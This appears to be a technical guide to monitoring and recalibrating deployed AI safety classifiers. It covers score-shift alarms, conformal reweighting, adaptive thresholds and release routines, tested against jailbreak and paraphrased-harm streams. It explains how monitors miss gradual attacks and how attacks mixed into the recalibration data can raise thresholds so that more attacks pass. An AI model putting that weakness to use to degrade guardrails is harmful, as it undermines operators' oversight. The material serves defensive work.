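An operator can't have people label large samples every hour, but software can compare recent scores with older ones continuously. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested such a monitor with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. It is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D_w = \sup_x \left|\hat F_w(x) - \hat F_{\text{ref}}(x)\right|$$

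Here *F̂*_w(*x*) is the share of the last *w* scores that are at or below *x*, and *F̂*_ref(*x*) is the same share in a fixed set of reference scores. If 98% of the reference scores are at or below 0.5 but only 70% of the last 100 are, the statistic is at least 0.28. The monitor raises an alarm when the statistic passes a limit. To set that limit, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams without shift, recorded the statistic's highest value in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values.

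The main test covered four classifiers: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two small ones that Leong had fine-tuned. Each stream started with 500 harmless prompts and then switched entirely to one of five kinds of shifted prompts, such as paraphrased harmful requests or public jailbreaks. Each classifier was tested on each kind of shift with 20 random seeds and two window sizes, 100 and 200 scores, for a total of 800 runs.

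In 694 of the 800 runs (86.8%), the monitor raised an alarm after the switch and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. All 800 shifted streams eventually set off an alarm, so the other 106 runs failed because of false alarms. With the shorter window, the alarm came an average of 39.7 inputs after the switch. The delay varied with the classifier and the shift, from about 24 inputs for a small classifier on jailbreaks to 94 for Llama Guard 3 on prompts in Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore.

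These results provide little evidence about whether a monitor can detect a loss of accuracy. The reference prompts were harmless and the shifted ones mostly harmful, so a guardrail that correctly gave the new prompts high scores would set off the alarm too. Leong acknowledges this and describes the benchmark as detecting a constructed change in scores.

The switch was also far more abrupt than most real changes. In a simulation where harmful prompts made up a constant share of the traffic, that share had to reach 20% before the KS monitor detected the change at least 80% of the time. Two older methods, CUSUM and EWMA, accumulate small deviations over time instead of looking at one window. They detected a share of 4%, the smallest Leong tested, but only after more than 900 inputs. A rise in harmful requests from 0.1% to 1% of traffic would be a serious change for most services, but 1% is well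 below the smallest share tested.

The other difficulty is false alarms, which occurred on 2.0% to 9.5% of the 500-prompt streams without a shift, depending on the classifier. A service with a million requests a day has 2,000 stretches of that length, so even the lowest rate would mean about 40 false alarms a day. An operator therefore has to set the limit using much longer streams.

Varied traffic causes more false alarms. Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations, and scored them with one of the small classifiers. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% because the monitor reacts to any difference in scores. Recalibrating the limit on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. It is unclear whether CUSUM handles varied traffic better, since its false-alarm rate was 100% in one run and 6.6% in another.

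For long deployments, Leong recommends a reference that moves forward with the traffic. This prevents alarms about gradual, harmless changes, but a slow rise in attacks would also become part of the reference. A second, fixed reference would let the operator notice changes that build up over months.

### Alarms closer to the error rates

A monitor is more useful if it estimates an error rate instead of looking for any change. Shire and Kim compared both approaches on probes whose underlying language model had been updated. Their preferred check scores stored benign prompts with the new model, then estimates the false positive rate (FPR) from the mean and spread of those scores. In the first phase of their study, it flagged 91.8% of the cases where the FPR had doubled or halved and cleared 89.8% of the others. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test on the same scores flagged more of the damaging updates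 but cleared only 54.3% of the harmless ones.

This check needs no new labels because the operator knows the stored prompts are benign. But it can't detect a change in what users send, since the stored prompts stay the same.

Sandoval and Topcu's monitor checks a guardrail's verdicts on live traffic. It uses probes trained on the guardrail's activations to estimate the chance that each verdict conflicts with the operator's policy. One probe checks "safe" verdicts for missed harm, and another checks "unsafe" verdicts for harmless content that was blocked. A sustained rise in suspected errors sets off an alarm, and the probe that triggered it shows whether misses or false flags have increased.

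The monitor was tested on Llama Guard 3 by gradually adding one of ten categories of harm that the probes hadn't been trained on. It raised an alarm in all 100 runs, but by then the added category made up a median of 11.5% of traffic, over a hundred times the prevalence of harm in the million-request example.

After an alarm, the operator labels a sample of current traffic and uses it to update the probes. The operator deploys the update only if the detection rate and the share of harmless inputs blocked stay close to their old values on separate labelled data. If no update passes, the operator labels more data. If none has passed by the time the labelling budget runs out, the operator fine-tunes the guardrail itself. Updating the probes was enough in 79 of 100 simulated episodes. The labels came from a language model, GPT-5-Nano, and matched human labels well but not perfectly, so the repaired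 system may have learned some of that model's mistakes.

### Reweighting old calibration data

When the mix of traffic changes, the operator may be able to reuse the old calibration set by giving more weight to inputs that have become more common. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended conformal methods in this way. Each calibration input gets a weight *w*(*x*), which is how common such an input is in the new traffic divided by how common it was in the old. For a guardrail, the conformal p-value becomes

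$$p_w(x) = \frac{w(x) + \sum_{i:\,s_i \ge s(x)} w(x_i)}{w(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)}$$

With all weights equal to 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

Suppose a calibration set has 1,800 coding prompts and 200 security questions, all benign. At the current threshold, the guardrail flags 6 of the coding prompts and 14 of the security questions, so its false positive rate (FPR) is 20 in 2,000, or 1%. Then security questions grow from 10% to 30% of traffic. To match the new mix, the operator weights each security question by 0.30 / 0.10 = 3 and each coding prompt by 0.70 / 0.90 = 0.78. The weighted FPR is (6 × 0.78 + 14 × 3) / 2,000, or 2.3%, and the operator can raise the threshold until it returns to 1%.

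The estimate is noisier than before because it depends heavily on 200 inputs. A common formula for the effective sample size is

$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}$$

This gives about 1,385 here, compared with the 2,000 inputs in the set.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested their method on measurements of noise from aircraft wings. The method gives each prediction a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. When they deliberately changed the mix of inputs, the ranges contained the true value 82.2% of the time. Applying the correct weights brought this back up to 90.8%.

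The researchers already knew the weights in that experiment, but an operator has to estimate them. The method also assumes that the relation between inputs and labels hasn't changed, and it can't make up for inputs missing from the calibration set. If the old set had contained no security questions, no weighting would have shown how often the guardrail flags them.

### Why the weights collapsed

Leong estimated weights by training a simple classifier on each guardrail's internal representation of the text to distinguish old inputs from new ones. The more an old input resembled the new ones, the more weight it received. The software kept every weight between 0.1 and 10 to avoid extreme values.

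For three of the four guardrails, the classifier separated old inputs from new ones perfectly. It therefore gave every calibration input almost no chance of being new, and the software raised all the weights to the minimum of 0.1. These equal weights had no effect and gave an effective sample size of 300 out of 300, which an operator could easily mistake for a sign of success.

Each input's representation had 768 to 4,096 numbers, but there were only a few hundred inputs. With so many numbers per input, a classifier can separate almost any two small groups. Leong confirmed this for one guardrail by randomly splitting data that had no shift. The classifier labelled 94% of its training examples correctly, but its AUROC on other examples was 0.53, close to chance.

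Compressing the representations to 32 numbers made the weights useful again. Leong measured how often the system's answer, which could be "safe", "unsafe", both or neither, included the true label, with a target of 90%. On jailbreak prompts, this share rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The system may have achieved this by answering "both" more often, which always includes the true label but doesn't show whether a prompt is safe. Leong didn't count these answers. In addition, the calibration examples were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, which is a larger change than the method is designed to correct.

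An operator who estimates weights should test the classifier on inputs it wasn't trained on. An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier barely separates old traffic from new. An AUROC near 1 means old and new traffic hardly overlap, so the operator needs new calibration data instead of new weights.

### Adjusting the threshold after every error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid estimating the shift altogether. Their method makes the system more cautious after each error and slightly less cautious after each success. In a guardrail, an error would be a false flag, and the operator would apply this update after each benign input:

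$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

The long-run target is α, and α_t is the FPR that the operator currently uses to pick a threshold from the calibration scores. err_t is 1 after a false flag and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the step size.

A strict target such as 1% needs a step size γ much smaller than 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used for stock-market predictions with a 10% target. With a 1% target and γ at 0.005, one false flag lowers α_t from 1% to 0.505%, which raises the threshold. Each benign input that passes raises α_t by 0.005 percentage points, so it takes 99 of them to undo one false flag. Three false flags in a row push α_t below zero, and the guardrail then flags nothing until about 97 more benign inputs have passed.

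Smaller steps take longer to correct an error. Gibbs and Candès prove that, after *T* updates, the average error rate differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}$$

Guaranteeing an average within 0.1 percentage points of a 1% target takes about 199,000 benign inputs when γ is 0.005 and about 9.9 million when γ is 0.0001.

The proof requires no assumption about how traffic changes, but *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that the guarantee is weaker because it covers only the average over the whole stream. A guardrail that flagged nothing for 99 hours and everything in the next hour could satisfy this guarantee. The average also doesn't measure the detection rate.

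The update also needs the true label of each input. If harm is rare, the operator can treat unflagged inputs as benign, but someone still has to review the flagged ones. If the operator skips that review and counts every flag as a false positive, the update holds the flag rate constant. During a wave of attacks, the extra flags would then raise the threshold and let more attacks through.

### Which changes reweighting can repair

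In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how two kinds of change affect a guarantee. Their experiment used software that sorts customers' requests by intent, not a filter for harmful content. The software acts on a request only when it is confident enough, and at least 90% of those decisions are meant to be correct. Coverage is the share of requests it acts on.

One change raised the share of requests that fit none of the known intents to 30%. The other turned some of the software's confident, correct decisions into errors without altering the requests.

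| Change | Repair | Correct decisions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| More requests outside the known intents | None | 75.3% | Not given |
| The same | Exact weights | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| The same | Estimated weights | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% of confident decisions now wrong | New labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| 10% of confident decisions now wrong | New labels | None certified | 0% |

Exact weights corrected for the first change, but the software then acted on fewer than half of the requests. Estimated weights let it act on more requests but missed the 90% target. Weights can't correct for the second change, because the new inputs look exactly like the old ones. For a guardrail, the closest equivalent to this is a new policy that forbids something previously allowed. Only new labels can correct for this kind of change, and even they failed when the change was large.

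Monitoring was also slow. Priye and colleagues labelled 5% of the traffic and checked for changes at 40 points. When 2.5% of confident decisions had become wrong, the monitor detected this within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. An operator who waits for an alarm may therefore make many bad decisions before it comes.

### Replacing the model without changing users' thresholds

An operator's own model updates can change a guardrail's false positive rate (FPR). Shire and Kim froze probes with a 1% FPR and then replaced the underlying model with a later public version. In the first phase, the FPR at least doubled in eight of nine cases. The second phase used other kinds of update and a different input format, and the FPR at least doubled in two of nine cases and at least halved in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

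*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) recommends retraining safety classifiers at every model update, because small simulated changes to a model's representations made the classifiers fail. In Shire and Kim's tests on real updates, however, the probes still ranked prompts well, and in the first phase, setting a new threshold on benign prompts brought the average FPR back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. It therefore makes sense to try a new threshold first and retrain if detection at that threshold has fallen.

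A new threshold is awkward when many customers have written the old one into their own systems. Berlin, who works at Cisco, solves this by converting each model's raw scores to a scale on which every value stands for a fixed FPR:

| Converted score | Share of benign inputs at or above it |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.30 | 1% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% |
| 0.85 | 0.001% |
| 0.95 | 0.0001% |

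Between these points, the converted score changes linearly with the logarithm of the FPR. For example, an FPR of 0.03% corresponds to a score of about 0.60.

For each new release, the developer scores a large set of benign inputs and fits a new conversion for the raw scores. If 0.1% of the inputs score at least 0.82 with the old model and 0.1% score at least 0.91 with the new one, both raw scores are converted to 0.50. A customer who blocks everything at 0.50 or above can therefore keep the same threshold. The conversion comes as a file of under 200 kilobytes, whatever the size of the calibration set.

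In Berlin's card-fraud test, the relative error in the FPR was at most 2.3% for targets from 10% down to 0.1%, and 7.2% at 0.01%. The test used one random split and one model, with no shift. The claim that the conversion keeps thresholds stable across releases is therefore based on its design, not on a trial with two releases.

Confirming scores at the top of the scale takes far more data than most operators have. By Berlin's planning rule, confirming the score of 0.85 to within 50% takes about 1.6 million benign inputs. Below the range of the data, the software extrapolates in a straight line. Keeping the false positive rate constant also doesn't guarantee a constant detection rate.

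### A recalibration routine

1. Decide in advance what triggers a recalibration. Any change to the guardrail, its prompt or the model beneath a probe should do so, as should a new policy, language or type of customer. An alarm or a jump in the flag rate should trigger a labelled sample first, and a recalibration only if the sample shows that the FPR has moved.
2. Collect fresh benign inputs from current traffic, including what the guardrail flagged as well as what it passed. People should check the highest-scoring ones. If only the model has changed, the stored benign set may be enough.
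3. Set the new threshold and test it on separate benign inputs and on stored attacks, family by family.
4. Run the new version alongside the old one on live traffic, recording its decisions without enforcing them.
5. Record the version of the guardrail and of any model it reads, the source and dates of the calibration data, the target, the threshold and the measured error rates.
6. Release to a small share of traffic first, and keep the old version ready to restore. Agree beforehand on the results that would require a rollback.

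Reviewers can compare two versions in step 4 by reading only the requests on which they disagree. Suppose the old version flags 10,890 requests in a day and the new one flags 10,500:

| | Requests | Harmful in a sample of 300 | Estimated harmful | Estimated benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both | 8,000 | Not needed | | |
| Flagged only by the old version | 2,890 | 9 | 87 | 2,803 |
| Flagged only by the new version | 2,500 | 24 | 200 | 2,300 |

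The new version catches about 113 more harmful requests and raises about 500 fewer false flags. Requests that both versions flag, or that both pass, can't affect these differences.

Restoring an old threshold works only if the guardrail scores inputs as it did when that threshold was set. If the model that a probe reads has changed, the operator has to restore the earlier model too or set a new threshold for the current one.

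### Attacks in the recalibration data

Attacks in the recalibration data raise the threshold, as labelling errors do, and they raise it most when attacks are most common. Suppose an operator resets the threshold every week so that the guardrail flags 1% of all traffic. In a quiet week, nearly all of that 1% is benign. If high-scoring attacks then grow to 0.8% of traffic, they make up most of the flagged 1%, and the new threshold flags only about 0.2% of benign requests. Attacks with slightly lower scores, which the old threshold would have caught, now pass.

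*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports the same effect in conformal tests, where outliers in the calibration data often made the realised error rate much lower than the target. Shire and Kim found that even a small share of harmful prompts in the benign set could sharply reduce a probe's detection rate after recalibration. An operator who monitored only the FPR wouldn't notice the problem, because the FPR falls when this happens.

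An operator can limit the damage by restricting who can add to the stored benign set and how many inputs any one account can contribute. The operator can also cap how far the threshold can rise without human approval. Before the new threshold goes live, the operator should run the stored attacks against it and investigate any fall in detection, even if the FPR is on target.
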